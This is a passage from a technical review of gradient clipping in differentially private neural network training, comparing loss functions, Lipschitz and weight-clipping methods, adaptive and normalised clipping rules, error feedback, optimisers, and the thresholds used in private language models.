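At the value Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot used on CIFAR-10, γ = 5, this factor is:

| Probability of the correct class | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
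| 0.9 | 0.00006 |

The focal loss makes the gradients of the worst-classified examples up to 40% larger, so it does not reduce the largest gradients. Under clipping, its benefit would come from shrinking the gradients of easy examples, which restores some of the difference in size that clipping removes. Suppose that, with cross-entropy, a hard example has gradient norm 20 and an example with q = 0.9 has norm 4. At C = 0.1, clipping scales both to norm 0.1. The focal loss cuts the second norm to about 0.0002 before clipping, so the hard example dominates the update.

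The focal loss also limits the logits. With ten classes, q reaches 0.9 once the correct logit is about 4.4 above the others, and the loss then has almost no effect on that example. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the logits apart. This may explain how the new loss holds the logits down late in training, when the squared error and the penalty R have almost no weight.

The new loss improved accuracy on the classes that are hard to learn. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 49% of its training images of cats with the new loss and 35% with cross-entropy, compared with 65% for non-private training.

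#### Evidence that clipping removed less

Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot's histograms for several epochs show shorter per-example gradients with the new loss than with cross-entropy. The plots count every norm above 100 as 100, so they do not show how long the longest gradients were. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the average clipped and unclipped gradients in each batch. Clipping changed the average gradient's direction less with the new loss on all three of their datasets.

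The cosines are direct evidence of smaller clipping bias, but they were measured only in the first epoch. On CIFAR-10 the focal loss had almost no weight then, so the plot essentially compares cross-entropy with squared error plus the penalty. It does not show whether the benefit lasted after the focal loss became dominant.

Their theoretical argument uses the upper bound that adds norms where it should multiply them, so it understates the benefit of keeping weights and activations small. In the earlier example, halving the norms of both reduces the sum from 21 to 11 but the product from 100 to 25.

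Comparisons between loss functions suggest that each term contributes. Squared error alone beat cross-entropy early in training, focal loss alone beat cross-entropy later, and adding the penalty to a combination of the two losses improved results further. Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot also tried absolute error in place of squared error, and it did worse on every dataset. The gradient of absolute error has the same size for each logit however close the logit is to its target, so with ten classes the output error always has norm 3.2. For squared error, the norm is only about 1 at the start of training, when the logits are near zero.

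Squared error also makes training converge faster in theory, which matters when the privacy budget limits the number of steps. The experiments do not separate this advantage from the effect of shorter gradients. Bao and Bindschaedler describe the new loss in their survey, but it is not among the eleven techniques they re-ran.

### Bounding gradients through the weights

Weight decay is a mild way to limit the weights directly. It uses no privacy budget because it depends only on the current weights, which are already differentially private. Strong weight decay helped Anil and colleagues train BERT, but it lowered both training and validation accuracy in the DeepMind experiments. In a fully normalised network, weight decay mainly changes how strongly each step affects the output.

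A stricter constraint can remove the need for clipping. A function is K-Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most a factor of K. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product formula gives a limit on the gradient that holds for every possible example.

Béthune and colleagues use this limit in place of the clipping threshold. Each training step works as follows.

1. Starting from a known limit on the input norm, calculate the largest signal that could enter each layer.
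2. Starting from the largest possible output error, calculate the largest error that could reach each layer.
3. Multiply the two to get the maximum gradient norm for each layer.
4. Compute the ordinary batch gradient, add noise in proportion to these maximum norms, and update the weights.
5. Rescale any weight matrix that now stretches its input by more than the allowed factor.

For cross-entropy with inputs of norm at most 1 and no biases, each layer's gradient norm is at most 1.41, so the full gradient of a network with four weight layers has norm at most 2.83. The average gradient has no clipping bias. The method never forms per-example gradients, so it is faster and uses less memory than DP-SGD.

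The drawback is that the noise must be scaled to the largest possible gradient. If most gradients have norm 0.1, DP-SGD can lower C to 0.1, but the four-layer Lipschitz network still needs noise for gradients of norm 2.83, about 28 times as much. Béthune and colleagues reduce this mismatch by keeping weight matrices as close as possible to orthogonal, since orthogonal matrices rotate signals without shrinking them. They also replace ReLU, which zeroes part of the signal, with a function that preserves the signal's norm by sorting values within small groups.

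The constraint also keeps the gradients fairly large. In a ten-class network whose logits have a norm of at most 1, the correct class's probability cannot exceed 24%, so the output error never falls below about 0.8. The true gradients therefore stay closer to their limit, but even well-classified examples keep influencing the updates.

In tests on nine tabular datasets, DP-SGD had an average AUC of 88.0 and the Lipschitz networks 87.9. Their scores differed by about a point or less on seven of the datasets. The Lipschitz network scored 8 points lower on "campaign" and 8 points higher on "yeast", the smallest dataset, with 1,187 records. The comparison did not include the privacy loss from searching for good settings. Béthune and colleagues also shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had sampled it randomly, a practice that Ponomareva and colleagues call inaccurate.

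### Weight clipping and its limits

Barczewski and Ramon limit the norm of each layer's weights to a maximum C, which here applies to weights and not to gradients. If a layer's weights are shorter than C, their method uses the actual norm, so the noise falls when the weights are small. For layer k, the gradient norm is at most

τ · X · (product of the maximum stretches of all later layers),

where τ is the largest possible output error and X is the largest norm of any input to layer k. The method divides the gradient by X, so that the remaining limit depends only on the weights.

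The proof has a gap if X is the largest input norm in the current batch, as Barczewski and Ramon define it. Suppose 100 examples have input norm 1 and identical gradients of norm 1, so that their sum after dividing by X has norm 100. Adding one example with input norm 10 raises X to 10 and reduces the norm of the first 100 examples' contribution to 10, so the sum changes by far more than the limit for a single example. Fixing X in advance would close the gap.

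Ordinary group normalisation does not fit this approach, because dividing by a very small standard deviation can greatly amplify a signal and its error. Barczewski and Ramon therefore divide by the standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger. The layer can then shrink signals but never amplify them, so weak signals stay weak.

They report that weight clipping outperforms existing methods on a range of popular datasets. It removes the bias in their straight-line example, where gradient clipping converged to the wrong line, but it can introduce another. If the true line has a slope of 3 and the weights cannot exceed 1, training cannot find it. Béthune and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their method, which replaces a bias in the optimiser with a bias in the functions the network can represent.

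This bias affects classifiers less than regression models. Scaling down the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms scales all the logits equally, so any such classifier can make the same predictions with small weights. But its logits are then closer together, so noise can more easily change the prediction.

Depth is a greater difficulty because the layers' bounds multiply. Barczewski and Ramon bound the stretch of a convolution with 3 × 3 filters by three times its weight norm. With weight norms of 1, five such layers above the first would give a factor of 243, even if the real stretch were much smaller. Lowering each weight norm to 1/3 removes this factor but may shrink the signal at every layer.

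Residual networks have a similar problem. Each block adds its output to its input, so a block whose main path never amplifies a signal can still double it. WRN-40-4 has 18 blocks, so in the worst case the signal grows by a factor of about 262,000. Noise on that scale would drown out any gradient, so this bound cannot replace clipping in the kind of network that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

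## Choosing the clipping threshold and changing the clipping rule

Large networks still need clipping, so the remaining remedies leave the network unchanged and adjust either the threshold C or the rule that shortens the gradients. Any rule that processes each example's gradient separately and never returns a vector longer than C is as private as standard clipping with the same noise multiplier σ.

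### A small fixed threshold

The simplest approach is to fix a small C and tune the learning rate to match. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best private results on large models often came from very small thresholds (0.1 for fine-tuning the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and 1 for image networks on ImageNet). In the GPT-2 runs, clipping shortened every gradient at every step. On three sentence-classification tasks, it shortened 20% to 60% of the gradients.

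Small thresholds became common partly because setting the threshold C too low does little harm. Once clipping shortens every gradient, a higher learning rate makes up for a lower C, although clipping then keeps only the gradients' directions. Changing the learning rate can't remove the extra noise that comes from setting C too high.

The clipping threshold C and the learning rate η have to change together. Bu and colleagues reproduced a search on ImageNet in which ResNet-18 reached 45% accuracy at the best setting. Doubling C cut this to 31%, and quadrupling it left the network at 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Much of this drop probably comes from step size, since raising C without lowering η lengthens every step. In their grid of results, the good settings lay along a diagonal, where a higher C went with a lower η.

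The DeepMind recipe that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 weakens this link by dividing both the clipped gradients and the noise by C. A gradient with norm above C then contributes a vector of norm 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, regardless of C. The link remains for smaller gradients. A gradient of norm 0.5 contributes a vector of norm 0.5 at C = 1 but 0.25 at C = 2, so both settings still need some tuning.

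With optimisers such as Adam, C can stop affecting the size of the step. Adam divides its running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If clipping shortens every gradient, cutting C to a tenth makes both the first average and the square root ten times smaller, so the step stays the same.

### Following a quantile of the gradient norms

A fixed threshold does not adjust when gradients grow or shrink during training. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* describes a threshold that tracks a chosen quantile of the norms, such as the median. The method was designed for federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its weights. It therefore clips each user's update instead of each example's gradient, but the same rule protects individual examples if each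 user holds only one.

Let γ be the share of updates that should escape clipping, and let b be the share that did in the latest round. After each round, the threshold changes by

C ← C · exp(−0.2(b − γ)).

With γ = 0.5 and 80% of updates below the threshold, C falls by about 6% in a round. If clipping shortens every update, C rises by about 10% a round and grows tenfold in 23 rounds. The researchers start at C = 0.1 because a threshold that starts too low rises quickly, while one that starts too high adds a lot of noise before it can fall.

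The share b depends on private data, so the method adds noise to it as well. Each user sends one extra bit that records whether clipping shortened the update. Treating the bit as +½ or −½ gives the count a sensitivity of ½. If the noise on the count has standard deviation σ_b, the noise multiplier for the updates, z, must satisfy

1/σ² = 1/z² + 1/(2σ_b)²,

where σ is the multiplier that a fixed threshold would need for the same privacy. With 100 users per round, σ_b = 5 and σ = 1, z is about 1.005. Tracking the quantile therefore costs only 0.5% more noise.

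The researchers compared clipping at the median with the best of five fixed thresholds on six tasks. They used 100 users per round and, for each task, the most noise that reduced performance by no more than 5%.

| Task | Best fixed C | Result with fixed C | Result with median clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.37 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
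| EMNIST autoencoder (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Shakespeare (text) | 0.95 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Stack Overflow, logistic regression | 16 | 56.1 | 51.5 |

Median clipping matched the best fixed threshold on five tasks without any search for C, which is useful because update norms ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the tasks. On the sixth task, very aggressive clipping worked best, and a lower quantile might have suited it better. These tests used noise multipliers of at most 0.1, far too low for a useful guarantee with 100 users. The researchers calculated that a guarantee of ε = 5 would require a million users, with between 570 and 8,550 of them in each round, and assumed that the accuracies would carry over to that setting.

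Median clipping keeps the relative lengths of the shorter half of the updates and discards those of the longer half, which can leave a lasting bias. In the earlier problem with targets −3, −3 and 9, the best x is 1. For x between −3 and 3, the median gradient norm is x + 3, so clipping turns the gradients into x + 3, x + 3 and −(x + 3). Their sum is positive, so gradient descent lowers x until it reaches −3, where the median is zero and training stops. A fixed threshold of 1 ends slightly closer to the best x, at −2.5.

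*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives another example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a bias that never vanishes. It proves that changing the quantile over time can control this bias, even when gradients include extreme outliers. In private training, however, a higher quantile also means more noise.

A moving threshold may also make exploding gradients worse. If all gradient norms double, C soon doubles too, so clipping removes the same share as before. But with plain SGD, the noise in each step also doubles. The weights then drift twice as fast, by the earlier drift formula, which can further increase the gradient norms of an unnormalised ReLU network. A fixed C keeps the noise constant but clips more as the gradients grow.

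Adaptive clipping has also failed in practice. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes next-word models for Google's phone keyboard. With adaptive clipping, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Starting with a small threshold avoided such failures, which came from large noise at the start, and accuracy eventually caught up. The team also used the quantile estimate only to find a good threshold, which they then fixed at 5.

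### Normalising every gradient

Bu and colleagues removed the threshold instead of tracking it. If a small C clips nearly every gradient, clipping is almost the same as dividing each gradient by its own norm. Their simplest rule, AUTO-V, does exactly that:

g → g/‖g‖.

Every example then contributes a vector of length 1, so the noise has standard deviation σ and there is no C to choose. The argument for this rule is that the noise must be large enough to hide the longest contribution allowed, so a shorter contribution adds less signal without reducing the noise.

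AUTO-V discards all information about length, including the lengths of short gradients, which ordinary clipping would have kept. The recommended version, AUTO-S, adds a small constant to the denominator:

g → g/(‖g‖ + 0.01).

| Gradient norm | Standard clipping, C = 1 | AUTO-V | AUTO-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
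| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.9999 |

AUTO-S preserves the order of gradients by length but makes the differences tiny, so a gradient of norm 100 ends up only 1% longer than one of norm 1. It also magnifies a gradient of norm 0.01 fifty-fold, so examples the network has almost learned have nearly as much influence as those it gets wrong. The focal loss does the opposite, shrinking the gradients of easy examples.

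The constant is meant to prevent training from stalling. With targets −3 and 3, AUTO-V stalls everywhere between the targets, while standard clipping stalls only between −2 and 2. With AUTO-S, the average at x = 2 points the right way but is only about 0.004, compared with a true gradient of 2. An average that small would take many steps to have an effect, and noise could easily hide it.

Bu and colleagues prove that with AUTO-S the true gradient norm can shrink towards zero at the same rate as in ordinary SGD. For AUTO-V, their bound on this norm never falls below the gradient spread. Both results assume that gradients are distributed symmetrically around their average, and the evidence for this in real networks is fairly weak.

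AUTO-S had higher average accuracy than standard clipping in all eight image comparisons, but only by 0.06 to 0.42 percentage points. These gains are reported as statistically significant, although several confidence intervals overlap. On four sentence-classification tasks with RoBERTa-base at ε = 3, AUTO-S beat standard clipping on three, by at most 0.8 points, and was 0.5 points worse on the fourth.

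Normalisation and clipping at a small threshold gave nearly the same results when GPT-2 was trained to write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. The descriptions were scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Standard clipping at 0.1 and AUTO-V both scored 61.519 at ε = 3 and 63.189 at ε = 8. The scores are identical because standard clipping shortened every gradient, so its gradients differed from AUTO-V's only by a factor of 0.1, which the optimiser, a variant of Adam, cancels. AUTO-S scored slightly lower at ε = 3 (61.340) and slightly higher at ε = 8 (63.600).

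The main benefit is therefore that tuning takes less computation. Bu and colleagues estimate that tuning only the learning rate, instead of both it and C, takes a fifth as much.

### Carrying the clipped part forward

Error feedback adds back, in later steps, what clipping removes from the gradients. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea from signal processing, where engineers use it to cancel rounding errors. Its algorithm, DiceSGD, uses two thresholds and keeps a running error vector e, which starts at zero.

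1. Clip each per-example gradient to C₁ and average the results.
2. Clip e to C₂ and add it to the average. Call the sum v.
3. Add Gaussian noise to v and update the weights.
4. Add the true average gradient of the batch to e, and subtract v.

Training can settle only where v averages to zero and e has stopped changing. Under the update in step 4, e stops changing only if the true average gradient equals v, so the true average gradient must also be zero. In the problem with targets −3, −3 and 9, e settles at −1/3, which cancels the push that clipping gives x when x is at its best value.

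The stored error can also build up faster than the algorithm can release it. Suppose training on this problem starts at x = −2.5, with both thresholds at 1 and a small learning rate. The true gradient is much longer than any step the algorithm can take, so e keeps growing. When x reaches 1, e is still large, and it carries x to about 3 before x returns to 1.

DiceSGD never releases e, but it needs a new privacy analysis because each update depends on e, which contains unclipped gradients. Zhang and colleagues show that slightly more noise than in DP-SGD is enough, with the increase depending on C₂. They prove that the clipping bias disappears for any constant C₁, and report higher accuracy than DP-SGD at the same privacy level on image and language tasks.

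### Measuring length differently

Standard clipping treats all parameters alike, even if gradients are typically much larger in some than in others. *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, from October 2026, changes how the algorithm measures a gradient's length. It gives each parameter j a weight Gⱼ and clips according to

√(Σ Gⱼgⱼ²),

where Gⱼ is inversely proportional to the typical size of the gradient in that parameter. The noise variance in each parameter is proportional to 1/Gⱼ, and the weights are scaled so that the total noise variance is the same as in DP-SGD.

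If two parameters have gradients with typical sizes 3 and 1, their weights are 2/3 and 2. With C = 1, the rule clips the gradient (3, 0) to (1.22, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0.71), whereas standard clipping gives both length 1. The original ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 1.7 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so some information about relative size survives. The noise in the first parameter also grows by 22%, so its signal is no clearer than under standard clipping. In this example, the benefit is a better direction for the average update.

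The weights come from an average of the squares of past gradients that have already been clipped and noised, so they use no extra privacy budget. The method subtracts an estimate of the noise's contribution, which helped on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Two approximations weaken the theory. The ideal weights depend on per-example gradients, but the algorithm uses only noisy batch averages, in which opposing gradients have partly cancelled. The derivation also minimises an upper bound on the clipping bias, and this bound is above zero even when no gradient is clipped.

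The researchers compared the method with DP-SGD and AUTO-S on nine datasets, with five runs each. These are the accuracies on five of them:

| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD | AUTO-S | Curvature-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 86.45% | 86.46% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained network | 2 | 92.62% | 92.57% | 92.82% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 8 | 60.91% | 60.97% | 62.21% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 8 | 80.43% | 80.31% | 80.58% |
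| QNLI (questions and answers) | 8 | 85.79% | 86.10% | 86.29% |

Curvature-aware clipping had the highest average on all nine datasets. It beat DP-SGD by 1.3 points on ImageNette, 0.5 on QNLI and less than 0.3 elsewhere, often within the variation between runs. AUTO-S did no better than DP-SGD on three of the nine, which suggests its small gains in the original experiments do not carry over reliably.

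Adding the rule to two other private methods raised their accuracy by about 2 points on ImageNette, but adding it to a third slightly lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers attribute the drop to harder clipping of parameters with small gradients.

### Controlling the threshold through the weights

In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (February 2026), Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues adjust C using the network's weights, without measuring gradients. Every 10 to 100 steps, their algorithm calculates the squared singular values of one weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches signals in different directions. It then estimates an exponent ζ that measures how quickly the largest values thin out. A low ζ means that a few directions dominate.

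The algorithm smooths ζ over time and steers it towards 4, in a target range from 2 to 6. It raises C when ζ is above 4 and lowers C when ζ is below 4, limiting the size of each change. Since the weights are already private, this adjustment uses no privacy budget.

On five image datasets, the method was between 1.3 and 3 percentage points more accurate than DP-SGD with a fixed threshold, for example 73.9% against 71.7% on CIFAR-10. The DP-SGD baseline may have been weak. It reached only 94.2% on MNIST, compared with 98.1% at ε = 3 in the October paper, though the privacy levels may differ. The gains were much smaller against four other recent clipping rules, including automatic clipping. On CIFAR-10 with mildly unbalanced classes at ε ≈ 8, the new method reached 59.6% and the others between 59.2% and 59.5%, differences smaller than the new method's standard deviation of 0.6. One of the four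 other rules did better when the classes were more unbalanced.

The link between ζ and clipping is also uncertain. Partohaghighi and colleagues acknowledge that ζ does not directly estimate gradient norms or clipping bias. The threshold also depended on which layer they examined. Starting from 1, C rose to 2.3 over 24 checks of the first layer but only to 1.27 when they used the output layer, which is close to a fixed threshold. The controller could also create a feedback loop. Accumulated noise should make the weights look more random, with fewer dominant directions, and so raise ζ. The controller would then raise C, which adds more noise. Partohaghighi and colleagues kept C between 1 and 3 in this experiment, which would limit this feedback.

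### Optimisers that ignore gradient length

If clipping mainly shortens the average gradient, as in the analysis by Gaponov and colleagues, an optimiser whose steps don't depend on that length should lose less from it. Muon, for example, treats each layer's gradient, averaged over recent steps, as a matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1 before taking a step. Shrinking the whole gradient therefore doesn't change the step, so reducing singular values of 10 and 0.1 to 1 and 0.01, for example, has no effect.

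Noise still matters, because clipping away 99% of the signal does not reduce the noise. Muon also enlarges weak directions, including those that contain mostly noise. The experiments by Gaponov and colleagues support Muon as a private optimiser, but they all used C = 1, so they do not test how sensitive it is to the threshold.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a network of 2 million weights at ε = 8, with the learning rate and momentum tuned for each optimiser and batch size. Muon had the lowest average test loss at every batch size except 10,000, where DP-SGD was marginally better. Muon's lead exceeded one standard deviation only at the smallest and largest batch sizes, 64 and 25,000. DP-SGD may also have been slightly under-tuned, since its best learning rate was often the highest one tested.

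The language-model results depended much more on batch size. The researchers trained a GPT-style model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens of web text, again at ε = 8. Muon had the lowest loss with batches of up to 256 sequences, but its lead was at most 0.09. Adam had the lowest loss from 512 to 2,048, and Scion, a relative of Muon, from 4,096 upwards. The lowest loss overall was Adam's 6.33 at a batch size of 1,024, compared with Muon's best of 6.51 at 2,048. Each result comes from a single run.

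Privacy removed most of Muon's advantage over Adam. Without privacy, Muon reached a loss of 4.10 at a batch size of 1,024, compared with 4.82 for Adam. A loss of 4.10 corresponds to choosing among about 60 equally likely tokens, while the best private loss of 6.33 corresponds to about 560. Ignoring gradient length does not remove the noise, which probably accounts for much of the gap between private and non-private training.

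Adam's private version has a related weakness. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) explains that the noise inflates Adam's estimate of the squared gradient by the same amount for every weight. If the noise dominates, Adam divides every weight's gradient by nearly the same number and behaves much like SGD.

Their alternative updates only the largest coordinates of the noisy gradient and saves the rest for later steps. The non-private original updates about 1% of coordinates. This is also a form of error feedback, but it acts after clipping and noise, so it cannot recover what clipping removed. With C fixed at 1, the method reached 71.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, against 71.0% for DP-SGD, but only 50.5% at ε = 2, against 52.4%.

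### Thresholds in private language models

Private language models have used quite different thresholds, partly because they clip different things:

| Model | What the threshold limits | C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and RoBERTa, fine-tuned | One example's gradient | 0.1 |
| GPT-style model, 30 million weights, trained from scratch | Gradient of one 1,024-token sequence | 1 |
| Gboard next-word models | One user's whole update | 5 |
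| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights, trained from scratch | Gradient of one 1,024-token sequence | Not published |

Google's *VaultGemma* report gives the number of steps, the batch size and the noise multiplier, but not the clipping threshold C. Its scaling laws predict the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, and do not include C either. For each combination of model size and noise ratio, the team trained seven models with different learning rates and fitted a curve to find the best rate.

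Not reporting the clipping threshold C makes sense if C was low enough to clip nearly every sequence's gradient, because the learning-rate search would then compensate for its value. VaultGemma also normalises the input to every attention and feedforward layer, which should keep activations, and therefore gradient lengths, fairly steady across sequences. But without C or the share of gradients clipped, outsiders cannot tell how much information clipping removed from the gradients of VaultGemma, the largest openly released language model trained from scratch with differential privacy.
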